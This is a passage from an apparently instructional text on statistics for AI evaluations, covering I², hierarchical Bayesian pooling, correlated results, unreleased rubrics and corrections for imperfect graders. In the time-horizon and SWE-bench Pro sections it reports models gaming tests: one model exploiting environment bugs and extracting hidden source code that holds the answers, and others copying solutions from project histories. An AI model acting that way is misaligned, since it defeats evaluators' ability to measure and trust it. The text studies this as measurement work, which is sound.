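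A high I² also needs care, because studies can produce one even when they agree on the direction of an effect. Ma and colleagues calculated I² for many features of coding agents' behaviour. For the number of turns an agent takes, I² was 91%, yet shorter runs succeeded more often in 111 of 119 usable configurations, and the reverse was true in only four. The effect varied greatly in size but rarely in direction. For the error rate, I² was lower, at 69%, although the configurations split 47 to 48 on the direction of the effect. Counting how many results point each way, as Ma and colleagues did, is a simple and useful addition to I².

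They then used a regression across configurations to look for what might explain the differences. The framework (the software that gives a model its tools and workflow) accounted for 64% of the variation in the effect of run length, compared with 10% for the family of language model. But with 43 frameworks, even randomly shuffled framework labels explained 33% on average. For six of the 13 continuous features they examined, the real labels explained no more variation than would be expected by chance.

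### Hierarchical Bayesian models

A hierarchical model extends the random-effects model by estimating each study's true effect θᵢ along with the overall average μ:

xᵢ ~ Normal(θᵢ, SEᵢ²)

θᵢ ~ Normal(μ, τ²)

In a Bayesian version, the analyst also specifies a prior distribution for μ and τ, which describes how plausible different values are before seeing the data. The model then gives a range of plausible values for τ instead of a single estimate. This range is especially helpful when there are few studies, although the prior then has more influence on the result.

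Each study's estimate moves towards the average, and imprecise studies move furthest. This is partial pooling. If μ is 3.6 and τ² is 8, the estimate for a study is:

estimated θᵢ = (8xᵢ + 3.6 SEᵢ²) / (8 + SEᵢ²)

The three gains of 10, 4 and 1 points become 5.7, 3.9 and 1.3. The gain of 10 changes most because its standard error is 4.

The UK AI Security Institute's HiBayES, released in 2025, is a framework and software package for fitting hierarchical Bayesian models to AI evaluations. It is designed for nested data, such as repeated runs within tasks and tasks within subject areas, and for evaluations with few data points. It can model passes and failures directly, so an analyst who has individual results does not have to assume that success rates are normally distributed.

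*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) applies a Bayesian model of this kind to 29,923 agent results from nine benchmarks, 54 models and 13 scaffolds (agent frameworks). The Bayesian model has separate terms for benchmarks, tasks, models and scaffolds, and for combinations of these, such as a model that does unusually well on one benchmark. The benchmarks contain 1,117 tasks, so the results cover less than 4% of the possible combinations of task, model and scaffold. Partial pooling makes such sparse data usable by letting the estimate for a rarely tested combination draw on related results.

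Analysts can also test whether pooling helps. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a trial in which novices attempted five laboratory tasks with either a language model or only the internet. The paper used cross-validation, which tests predictions on data left out of the fit, to compare statistical models that treated the tasks separately with models that partially pooled them. It chose a partially pooled model that also allowed for differences in participants' skill.

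Hierarchical models don't correct for skew by themselves. If the model assumes a normal distribution and one laboratory's result includes a real extreme score, the model will shrink that result almost entirely to the average because its standard error is large. An analyst with individual scores can use a log-normal or heavy-tailed distribution instead, but an analyst with only means and standard errors has already lost the information about the tail.

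### When results share tasks, models or graders

So far the two laboratories' results have counted as 19 separate observations. If both laboratories ran the same nine ordinary tasks, each of those tasks counts twice in the plain mean of 4.54, and the extreme task counts only once. Averaging the scores for each task first, and then across the ten tasks, gives 7.31.

Counting repeated runs as independent also makes results look more precise than they are, as in the earlier example of ten runs on each of 30 prompts. If system A ran each of its ten tasks five times with identical results, its standard error would appear to fall from 5.9 to 2.5.

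When k equally precise results have a correlation of ρ with one another, their average is only as precise as that of a smaller number of independent results:

effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Ten studies with ρ = 0.5 give as much information as 1.8 independent ones. If each has a standard error of 2, the standard error of their average is 1.5, whereas the usual formula gives 0.6. Shared errors also push results in the same direction, which makes Q and I² too low and the studies look more consistent than they are.

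Ma and colleagues treated each agent configuration as an independent study, but all of them ran on the same benchmark, 33 shared one framework, and three language models each appeared in six to eight frameworks. If the 119 usable results had a correlation of only 0.1, they would carry about as much information as nine independent results, and the uncertainty of any pooled average would be much larger than the usual formula gives. The even split on error rates is more reliable, because an error shared by all configurations would tend to shift them in the same direction.

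Shared tasks help when the aim is to compare systems. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends comparing systems item by item, because noise from the items cancels. If two systems' averages each have a standard error of 3 points, the difference has a standard error of 4.2 points when the averages are independent but 2.3 when their correlation is 0.7. *FORCE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of financial work, compares systems with a mixed model that has a separate term for each question's difficulty.

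Pooling more studies does not reduce a bias that comes from a grader they all share. If the same language model grades every study 3 points too generously, the pooled score is also 3 points too high, and comparing the studies does not reveal the error. The error cancels in a comparison between systems only if the grader is equally generous to all of them. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) separates variation due to items, prompt wordings, grading models and repeated calls. It treats items and wordings as samples from a larger population, but grading models as deliberate choices. Conclusions from this kind of analysis therefore apply to new items and wordings, but only to the graders used.

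Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, deal with dependence directly in a meta-analysis of how well people work with generative AI. They pooled 1,955 effects from 420 papers. Many experiments contributed several effects, for instance by comparing several AI tools with one control group, or by measuring both speed and quality. A three-level model separates the variation:

observed effect = average + experiment's deviation + deviation within the experiment + sampling error

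They also used robust standard errors, which treat each experiment as a cluster and allow its results to be correlated.

People with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone (95% interval 0.45 to 0.61), but 0.35 worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (0.18 to 0.52). The second comparison uses only 171 effects, because few experiments tested the AI by itself. Results varied widely between experiments in both comparisons (I² above 92%), so the narrow interval around 0.53 applies to the average effect and is a poor forecast for any one team.

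When Vaccaro and colleagues removed eight outlying experiments out of 54, the shortfall fell from 0.35 to 0.20 but remained statistically significant. Dividing by the SD puts different outcomes on a common scale but doesn't remove skew. By the same measure, system A would beat system B by 0.32 standard deviations, despite losing on nine of ten tasks. To be included, a paper also had to report SDs or enough information to calculate them, so a study that gave only a median completion time would usually not qualify. Since researchers often choose medians because their data are skewed, such a rule may exclude the most skewed results before pooling begins.

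## Scoring rubrics that are not released

Changing the weights in a pooled estimate cannot correct errors in the scores. Readers can look for such errors themselves only if they have the whole scoring instrument; otherwise they have to trust whoever did the scoring.

### Five parts that can be missing

An instrument can be partly public, and each missing part prevents a different check.

| Missing part | What a reader cannot check |
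|---|---|
| Rubric text | Whether the criteria fit the name of the score |
| Grader, including a model grader's prompt | How often the scores are wrong, and for which systems |
| Thresholds | Whether a slightly different cut-off would change the result |
| Rules for invalid runs | How many failures the evaluator discarded |
| Per-item scores | Whether a few items determine the average |

*Why clinical trial outcomes fail to translate into benefits for patients* (Heneghan, Goldacre and Mahtani, 2017) gives medical examples of how much some of these parts matter. In a review of flu drugs, the effect on pneumonia depended on whether the diagnosis came from laboratory tests, a doctor without such tests, or the patients themselves. The estimated risk of stroke from neck artery surgery depends on whether a neurologist or a surgeon examines the patients. In a review of 235 trials, 19% no longer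 had a significant result if patients who had dropped out were assumed to have had the outcome being measured.

Patients who drop out resemble runs that an evaluator declares invalid. If the evaluator reports the share d of runs it discarded and the success rate s on the rest, a reader can bound the success rate over all runs. It is at least s(1 − d), if every discarded run failed, and at most s(1 − d) + d, if every one succeeded. The agent in the earlier example had 60 successes, 25 clear failures and 15 doubtful runs. A reader who knows only the reported 71% and the discarded 15% can work out that the full rate is between 60% and 75%, even if the rule for discarding runs is secret.

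Many reports leave out parts of the scoring method with no sign that anyone meant to keep them secret. In *EvalCards*, Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues (2025) propose a standard summary sheet for evaluations. They ask reports to state the metric, how outputs are processed, scored and aggregated, and, for human graders, the criteria and instructions. Their sample sheet for the model Qwen3-4B-Base lists eleven capability scores but gives no metric for six of them. Their sheet for OLMo-2 lists a safety score of 80.6, also without a metric. The missing details may be in another document, since Dhar and colleagues note that developers often scatter them. But a pooler who can't find them has no more to work with than if the developer had refused to share them.

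A private test set is different from an unreleased rubric. Artificial Analysis keeps some tasks in its index private but publishes scoring rules, such as the zero for breaking a guardrail and the formula for converting Elo ratings. Outsiders cannot rerun the private tasks, but they can criticise the rules and apply them to their own tasks. If a developer publishes its questions but keeps its rubric secret, anyone can collect a model's answers, but no outsider can score them in the same way.

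### An index rated by the company's own models

In September 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, introduced a prototype R&D Automation Index, which estimates how much of the company's AI research and development is done by AI. It is one of three metrics in Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Anthropic used its own models to make the index's ratings.

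The levels come from a public scale by the research organisation Epoch AI. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the scale as running from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL3, AI can do large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4, a person gives only a general instruction and then supervises while the AI does most of the task. In August, Anthropic put 26% of its work at AL4, up from less than 1% in February. It put more than 90% at AL3 or AL4, and none at AL5.

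These descriptions leave a lot to the rater's judgment. "Large portions" of a task and "most" of it can be the same amount, so the line between AL3 and AL4 depends mainly on how closely a human directs the work. At least 64% of the work is just below that line. If another rater moved a tenth of that work above the line, the headline figure would rise from 26% to about 32%. The increase since February is too large for these borderline cases to explain, provided the same rater applied the same standard to similar records in both months.

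Outsiders cannot repeat the ratings because they are based on Slack messages and other internal records. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges that the field lacks standard methods and that using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work carries risks. People outside the company could test the ratings by rating a random sample of the same records and publishing how often they agree with Claude. Anthropic plans to give independent evaluators access comparable to that of its internal risk teams and to have them monitor such metrics, which may make this test possible.

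A staff survey can also be used to score a model. In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that its models posed a very low risk of automating research and development because Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily do the work of Anthropic's entry-level researchers. Most of the company's own autonomy tests had become too easy to be informative. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the judgement therefore rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

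METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR (2026) considered the survey weak evidence about overall risk because of its small sample, the granularity of its questions and its framing, and because earlier METR research had found it hard to get calibrated answers to similar surveys. The sample size alone is a serious limit, because even if all 16 people had answered no to a question, up to 17% of similar staff might have answered yes. Readers can calculate that figure from the sample size, but they need to see the questions to criticise them.

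### A test on 456 comparisons in medicine

Psychiatrists have studied whether unpublished instruments produce more favourable results. In *Unpublished rating scales*, Marshall, Lockwood and colleagues (2000) randomly sampled 300 trials from a register of about 4,000 trials of schizophrenia treatments. Half of the sample tested drugs and half tested other treatments. They excluded 107 trials, mostly because only an abstract was available or because the trial did not test a treatment. Another 44 reported no data from rating scales. The remaining 149 trials used 196 instruments to make 456 comparisons between treatment and control groups.

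Two people examined each trial, neither knowing what the other had found. One read the methods and references to check whether each scale had appeared in an indexed, peer-reviewed journal by the time of the trial report. The other read the results and recorded whether the treatment had performed better.

Marshall and colleagues used two definitions of success. The broad one accepted any significant difference claimed in the trial report, including a difference on a single item or halfway through the trial. The strict one required a significant difference in the overall score at the end of the trial. The relative risk is the success rate with unpublished scales divided by the rate with published ones.

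| Comparisons | Success with unpublished scales | Success with published scales | Relative risk | 95% interval from the counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All, broad definition | 74 of 133 (56%) | 131 of 323 (41%) | 1.37 | 1.12 to 1.68 |
| All, strict definition | 40 of 133 (30%) | 50 of 323 (15%) | 1.94 | 1.35 to 2.79 |
| Blind assessment, broad | 36 of 72 (50%) | 83 of 208 (40%) | 1.25 | 0.94 to 1.67 |
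| Blind assessment, strict | 25 of 72 (35%) | 40 of 208 (19%) | 1.81 | 1.18 to 2.75 |
| Drug trials, strict | 18 of 59 (31%) | 33 of 173 (19%) | 1.60 | 0.98 to 2.62 |
| Non-drug trials, strict | 22 of 74 (30%) | 17 of 150 (11%) | 2.62 | 1.49 to 4.63 |

The paper's abstract gives intervals of 1.12 to 1.68 and 1.35 to 2.79 for the main results, but its table gives 1.03 to 1.83 and 1.45 to 2.60. Applying the usual formula to the counts reproduces the intervals in the abstract. The formula also gives a wider interval for non-drug trials than the paper's 1.83 to 3.76, and an interval for drug trials that just includes 1, the value for no association.

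All these intervals treat the 456 comparisons as independent, although the average trial contributed three. If results within a trial had a correlation of 0.5 and each trial used only one kind of scale, the strict interval for all trials would widen to about 1.2 to 3.3, and the overall association would still hold.

The contrast between drug and non-drug trials is less certain. A gap at least this large between the two relative risks would arise by chance about one time in five. The strict success rate was also almost the same in both groups for unpublished scales and differed only for published ones. Marshall and colleagues estimate that about a third of the strict successes in non-drug trials would not have occurred with published scales. This roughly matches the counts, since at the published-scale rate the 74 comparisons with unpublished scales would have produced about 8 successes instead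 of 22, and the extra 14 are a little over a third of all 39. The estimate assumes that the scales caused the difference.

The strict judgement was unreliable at first. To test their raters, Marshall and colleagues had both of their teams assess the same 30 trials and measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. If two graders each pass 90% of outputs at random, they agree 82% of the time, so an observed agreement of 90% gives a kappa of only 0.44. The teams reached 0.86 on the broad definition but 0.43 on the strict one, with an interval from 0.04 to 0.84. The two most experienced raters then repeated the strict ratings independently and reached a kappa of 1, and the published results use their judgements. Their agreement on a second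 attempt is reassuring, but it doesn't show that other raters would apply the definition the same way.

### Why unpublished scales might favour a treatment

One possible explanation is that researchers leave out non-significant comparisons on unpublished scales. Readers may never learn that a home-made scale existed, whereas they would expect to see results from a well-known one. If unpublished scales had the same true success rate as published ones, 15%, then 40 successes would imply about 258 comparisons. The trial reports include only 133, so about 125 null results, or 57% of all null results, would be missing. Omitted comparisons would make up 49% of the total. As a rough comparison, Heneghan and colleagues cite a study of manuscripts submitted to a leading medical journal, in which 23% of planned outcomes went unreported. Omission could therefore explain much of the association, but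 it would have to be unusually common to explain all of it.

A similar explanation applies to AI. Outsiders are likely to ask questions when a developer omits a famous benchmark from a model's launch, but they have no way to notice when it omits one of several internal test suites.

Researchers may also drop unfavourable items from a scale after seeing the data. Marshall and colleagues point out that this is easier with an unpublished scale, which usually belongs to the researchers or their colleagues. They suggest this may be why the association was stronger in non-drug trials, where unpublished scales tended to have many items, than in drug trials, where they often had only one. Their study contains no direct evidence that anyone dropped items, but Heneghan and colleagues mention changes to a scale during the trial as a possible cause of the many results in favour of new arthritis drugs.

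Dropping criteria after seeing the results can give an AI system a misleading lead. Suppose two equally good systems are graded on ten criteria, and the difference between their scores on each criterion varies by chance with a standard deviation of 5 points. If one system's developer removes the three criteria on which it did worst relative to the other, its expected lead rises from zero to 2.3 points. This can happen without any intent to cheat, because it is easy to find fault with a criterion after seeing a bad result on it.

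Unpublished scales may also be more common in weak trials, such as those whose assessors know which patients received the treatment. Heneghan and colleagues cite a review in which such assessors exaggerated odds ratios by 36%. But Marshall and colleagues found the association under blind assessment too, at least on the strict definition, so unblinded assessment cannot fully explain it. They considered it possible, though implausible, that small or poor trials accounted for the rest. In AI evaluation, the equivalent would be internal tests with few runs, no error bars and graders who know which model they are scoring. Hiding the model's identity from graders is worthwhile, but Marshall and colleagues' results suggest it would not be enough.

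A more favourable interpretation is that custom instruments detect real improvements that standard ones miss. Marshall and colleagues see no good reason to think that unpublished scales are better at this. The possibility is harder to dismiss in AI, where standard tests quickly become too easy and a new internal test may be the only one on which two strong models still differ. A developer with such a test has a good argument for using it, but the argument would be more convincing if outsiders could see the test.

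The ratio of 1.94 is specific to schizophrenia trials and should not be used to correct AI scores. Marshall and colleagues also counted a scale as unpublished unless it had appeared in a journal, so their definition would include even a rubric that anyone can download from a code repository. They recorded only whether a scale was published, whereas Heneghan and colleagues summarise the study as if the unpublished scales were also unreliable and unvalidated.

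An estimate for AI would need a similar count of comparisons from a random sample of developers' reports. One person would record which parts of each instrument are public. A second person, without seeing those records, would record whether the developer's own model came out ahead. Each type of task would need a separate count, because developers may keep rubrics secret mainly in areas where their models happen to be strong.

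### Reasons to withhold a rubric, and what to release instead

A public rubric can become a training target. If a rubric gives a point for mentioning side effects, a developer can train a model to mention them in every answer, and the score will rise even if the advice is no better. For many tests, the rubric also contains the answers, so publishing a criterion such as "identifies the error in line 40" would spoil the question. Evaluators can often publish the general rules and keep the criteria for individual questions private.

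In tests of dangerous knowledge, the rubric may be hazardous, because a detailed marking scheme for a question about making a pathogen would be close to a set of instructions. Even publishing it years later could do harm, so the case for secrecy is strongest for these tests.

Companies also withhold evidence for commercial reasons. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026) examined how much AI speeds up the company's research. Anthropic gave METR extensive access, then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports the defence by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who argues that the details are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worry METR.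 He accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder for others to check.

His argument is reasonable for the details of what causes the speed-up. It is weaker for the method of measuring it, since a definition of "speed-up" or a rule for combining interview answers would usually tell a competitor little about how to train a model.

The most direct substitute for publishing material is to let an independent group see it, and the value of this depends on what the group can publish. In this case, METR had the right to disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on the redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. But much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so a second group might have reached a different conclusion from it, and readers cannot judge which would be right.

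Evaluation reports can be published without heavy redaction. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, each of which gave access to its most capable internal models. METR states that the companies redacted nothing important to the report's conclusions beyond what the report notes. A pooler can reasonably put more trust in a finding whose main evidence is public than in one that depends on the evaluator's word, even if the same evaluator reports both.

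Evaluators who keep a rubric secret can also have two graders score the same sample of outputs and report their kappa, a measure of agreement corrected for chance. A kappa as low as 0.43 would suggest that the scores depend heavily on who applies the rubric. Readers can conclude less from high agreement, because two graders can make the same mistake, especially if they are copies of one language model. Readers therefore also need the grader's error rate, measured against a trusted standard.

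When an evaluator replaces a test's questions, it can publish the old questions, rubric and scores. Outsiders can then grade the old outputs themselves and see how often they disagree with the published scores. The disagreement rate is less informative about the current version if the evaluator has changed its methods. This approach doesn't work for hazardous material.

An evaluator can also fix the rubric before the runs and prove it later by publishing a cryptographic hash in advance. The hash is a short code computed from the rubric's text, and it changes if any character does. After the runs, an auditor computes the hash again from the rubric that the graders used. If the two hashes match, nobody changed the rubric. The evaluator has to register only one rubric for each test, however, since someone who registered twenty could later present the one that gave the most flattering scores.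 A matching hash also doesn't mean the rubric was good.

### Excluding, separating or down-weighting

Anyone pooling results has to decide how to treat studies whose scoring rubrics are unpublished. Suppose five studies measure how many points a new method adds to an agent's success rate, each with a standard error of 2 points. The gains are 2, 3 and 4 points in the three studies with published rubrics, and 8 and 9 points in the two with unpublished rubrics.

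| Approach | Pooled gain | 95% interval | Weight of the unpublished pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five with equal weights | 5.2 | 3.4 to 7.0 | 40% |
| Published instruments only | 3.0 | 0.7 to 5.3 | 0% |
| Unpublished instruments only | 8.5 | 5.7 to 11.3 | 100% |
| Half weight for unpublished | 4.4 | 2.5 to 6.2 | 25% |
| Extra variance for unpublished | 3.6 | 1.5 to 5.8 | 12% |

Marshall and colleagues favour exclusion, and suggest that journals and systematic reviews refuse data from unpublished scales. Exclusion is simple and gives researchers a reason to publish their instruments. But it would remove 133 of the 456 comparisons (29%) in their sample, and it makes the interval in the example about 29% wider. If the larger gains are real, exclusion also makes the estimate too low.

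Excluding results scored with unreleased rubrics works badly where those results are most of the evidence. Public benchmarks show little about how far AI has automated work inside the companies that develop it, so a strict exclusion rule would leave reviewers with almost nothing to report on that question.

Analysing studies with published and unpublished rubrics separately keeps all the data and shows the disagreement between the two groups. In the example, the groups differ by 5.5 points, with an interval from 1.9 to 9.1. I² is 59% when all five studies are pooled but zero within each group, so all the excess variation is between the groups. The cause of the difference remains unclear, because the groups may also have tested different tasks or models. With only one or two studies in a group, the comparison may be too imprecise to detect a large bias. Separate results also don't suit readers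 who need a single number, such as the compiler of an index.

Down-weighting studies with unpublished rubrics reduces the bias they introduce but doesn't remove it. If these studies overstate the gain by b points, the pooled estimate is too high by b multiplied by their share of the weight. Halving the weight of each one cuts that share from 40% to 25%, so well over half of the original bias remains. The factor of one half is also arbitrary, since nothing in the data connects it to the likely size of the error.

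It is more principled to state how wrong the instrument might be. The pooler adds a variance ω² for this possible error to the usual sampling variance:

weight = 1 / (SE² + ω²)

The last row of the table uses ω = 4, which allows for errors of up to about 8 points in either direction. Anyone who disputes that figure can substitute their own. But the formula treats overstatement and understatement as equally likely. If overstatement is more likely, the pooler should first subtract the expected bias from the result, but often can't estimate that bias because the rubric is secret.

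This weighting also assumes that the instruments' errors are independent. If both unpublished studies used the same secret rubric, together they should get only about 11% more weight than one would get alone. Publishing twenty results from one secret rubric provides little more evidence about the rubric's accuracy than publishing one.

Separate analysis is best for most purposes, with the published-only estimate beside it as a check. Down-weighting makes sense when a single number is unavoidable and the pooler can defend a value for ω. With any method, the pooler should write down the rule before the results are known. Otherwise, the pooler could call an instrument insufficiently public because its result was unwelcome.

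## Errors from graders and scoring rules, and how to correct them

Outsiders can check scores against a published rubric, but the scores can still be wrong. A rule for handling doubtful runs, a faulty test or an error-prone grader can change a result by more than the gap between two competing models. Some of these errors can be corrected if someone still has the outputs and knows how often the grader is wrong.

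### One model with three time horizons

METR often summarises a model's ability as a 50% time horizon. This is not the time a model can keep running. As eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains, it is the time a human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR uses over 100 coding tasks that take humans from a few minutes to a day. It then fits a logistic curve to the results:

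chance of success = 1 / (1 + exp(−β log₂(h/t)))

Here t is the time a human takes to do a task, β is how steeply success falls with each doubling of t, and h is the horizon, the value of t at which the success curve crosses 50%.

In June 2026 METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had run on the same agent software. METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a forbidden strategy. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The horizon depends on what happens to these runs:

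| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not reported |

The scoring of a few long tasks can greatly change a model's estimated horizon, the task length at which its fitted success rate crosses 50%. Suppose, as an invented example, that a model completes 90% of one-hour tasks and tries ten 16-hour tasks, with four honest successes, three failures and three runs in which it cheats. A curve through the two success rates gives a horizon of 10 hours if the three cheating runs count as failures, 24 hours if they are excluded and 91 hours if they count as successes. A higher success rate on the long tasks flattens the curve, and because task length is on a logarithmic scale, a flatter curve crosses 50% at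 a much longer task length. Adding more short tasks would hardly narrow this range, because the model passes nearly all of them under any rule.

Discarding the cheating runs left METR with no data for several informative long tasks, which is why the upper limit is so high, at 11,400 hours (more than five working years). For an earlier model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR had estimated a horizon of 162 minutes, with a much narrower range of 75 to 350 minutes.

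Counting cheating as failure, which is the usual practice, measures the length of task that the model completes within the rules, although a model that cheated might also have managed the task honestly. Counting it as success measures the length of task that the model can pass by any means. Discarding the runs assumes that the model would have done as well on them as on the rest, which is doubtful if it cheats mainly when it is stuck. Counting cheating as failure is the most sensible of the three for judging useful work, but it depends on detection, because unnoticed cheating counts as success. METR does not consider any of the three figures robust, and it relied partly on other benchmark scores in judging that the model was not far beyond its competitors.

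### Broken tests and changed test conditions

SWE-bench Pro takes coding tasks from real software projects and uses hidden tests to decide whether a model's code works. The pass rate of leading models on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of those tasks are broken, and the company stopped recommending the benchmark.

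In OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro, an automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of these to be broken (27.4% of the benchmark), and a panel of engineers, five per task, judged 249 to be broken (34.1%). The 445 unflagged tasks had no deeper review, so the true number may be higher. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a forum post about a separate audit of the whole set, estimates that 15% to 24% of tasks are unsolvable. OpenAI also counted tasks whose tests are too easy to pass. Without those, its two figures fall to about 23% and 25%, which are closer to the forum post's estimate.

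Tests that are too strict reject correct code, and tests that check too little accept incomplete code, so the size of the net error is unknown. A model that scores 80.3% passes 587 tasks and fails 144. Its score on the 482 tasks that the engineers did not reject could be anywhere from 70% to 100%, depending on how many of the failures are among them. It must also have passed at least 105 of the rejected tasks, and weak tests or copying may explain some of those passes. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' change histories.

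Anyone with the individual results can remove the broken tasks and recompute the score. A change in test conditions is different because it changes what the model does. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games that a model must work out without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scores 62.7% with the Standard harness (the software that connects the model to the games) and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. The Standard harness lets the model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. These two scores also come from different settings for reasoning effort. At the "high" setting, Astra scores 54.8% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter, and at "max" it scores 62.7% and 98.6%.

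Astra's scores of 62.7% on the Standard harness and 99.9% on the Provider Adapter are both legitimate, but they measure different things. The Standard harness compares models under the same minimal conditions, while the Provider Adapter measures what a model can do with its developer's own memory features. Similar settings had already tripled the scores of GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes a widely repeated comparison, which TNW had also published, of Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, so Astra's comparable score is 62.7%. Re-scoring Astra's recorded moves could not convert one of its scores into the other.

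### What an imperfect grader does to a rate

Suppose a grader flags harmful outputs. Its sensitivity is the share of harmful outputs that it flags, and its specificity is the share of harmless outputs that it leaves unflagged. The flagged outputs consist of correctly flagged harmful ones and wrongly flagged harmless ones, so:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

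Solving for the true rate gives a correction known as the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which comes from disease screening:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If a grader with sensitivity 0.90 and specificity 0.95 flags 12% of outputs, the true rate is (0.12 − 0.05)/(0.90 − 0.05), or 8.2%. Among 1,000 outputs, the grader flags 74 of the 82 harmful ones and 46 of the 918 harmless ones, or 120 in all. A grader with sensitivity 0.70 and specificity 0.99 would flag 58 of the harmful outputs and 9 of the harmless ones, for a reported rate of 6.7%. Switching from the first grader to the second would nearly halve the apparent rate of harm without any change in the model.

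When harmful outputs are rare, specificity matters most because nearly every output is harmless and could be wrongly flagged. The first grader would flag 5% of outputs from a model that never produced anything harmful. If it flagged 4%, the correction would give a rate of −1.2%, which an evaluator would have to raise to zero. A clearly negative result suggests that the assumed error rates are wrong for these outputs.

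### Uncertainty about the grader

Evaluators usually have to estimate sensitivity and specificity from a calibration sample, a smaller set of outputs that humans have also graded. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give an interval that includes the uncertainty in both samples. Apart from small-sample adjustments, its squared standard error is:

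SE² = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + θ² × Se(1 − Se)/m₁] / (Se + Sp − 1)²

Here p is the observed rate among n automatically graded outputs, θ is the corrected rate, and Se and Sp are the grader's sensitivity and specificity. The calibration sample contains m₀ harmless and m₁ harmful outputs.

Suppose the first grader's error rates come from 200 randomly chosen outputs, of which about 16 are harmful. With 1,000 automatic grades, the 95% interval for the true rate runs from 3.9% to 12.6%. Treating the error rates as known would give 5.9% to 10.6%, which is much too narrow. About 60% of the variance comes from the estimate of specificity. Even millions of automatic grades would only narrow the interval to between 4.6% and 11.9%, so the evaluator should spend any extra money on human grading.

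Lee and colleagues tested their interval in 10,000 simulations at each of 21 true accuracies, with a grader of sensitivity 0.9 and specificity 0.7. It contained the true value about 95% of the time, whereas the interval from raw grades almost never did, except at a few accuracies where the two kinds of error cancelled out. They also tested their interval on real votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two anonymous answers. With GPT-4.1-mini as the grader and 10% of the votes used for calibration, the 95% intervals for six models' win rates contained the true rate 95% to 99% of the time. These intervals were 18 to 27 percentage points wide, too wide to separate models of similar quality.

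Correcting automatic grades does not always give a more precise estimate than using human grades alone. Lee and colleagues compared the two ways of estimating the rate, using the same number of human grades for each. None of the seven language-model graders they tried on Chatbot Arena made the estimate more precise, but GPT-4.1-mini did on AlpacaEval, another test of answers to general requests.

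### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) uses human grades to correct the average error of the automatic ones, without estimating sensitivity or specificity:

PPI estimate = automatic rate on the large set − (automatic rate − human rate on the human-graded sample)

Suppose a grader flags 12% of 1,000 outputs as harmful. In a separate random sample of 200, it flags 26 (13%), while humans judge 17 to be harmful (8.5%). The grader's rate is 4.5 points too high on the sample, so the prediction-powered inference (PPI) estimate is 12% minus 4.5 points, or 7.5%.

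A refinement called PPI++ decides how much to rely on the automatic grades:

PPI++ estimate = human rate + λ × (automatic rate on the large set − automatic rate on the sample)

With λ = 0 this is the human rate alone, and with λ = 1 it is ordinary PPI. The evaluator chooses the λ that minimises the variance, and for a poor grader that λ is close to zero. With λ = 0.5, the estimate in the example is 8.5 − 0.5 = 8.0%.

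Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, derive the variance of each method. Applying their formulas to a true rate of 8.2%, the first grader, 1,000 automatic grades and 200 human ones gives these typical intervals:

| Method | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw automatic grades | 12.0% | 10.0% to 14.0% |
| Human grades only | 8.2% | 4.4% to 12.0% |
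| Rogan–Gladen correction | 8.2% | 3.9% to 12.6% |
| PPI | 8.2% | 4.5% to 12.0% |
| PPI++ | 8.2% | 5.4% to 11.1% |

The raw grades have the narrowest interval, but it excludes the true rate. PPI++ does best here. Matching its precision with human grades alone would take about 350 human grades instead of 200.

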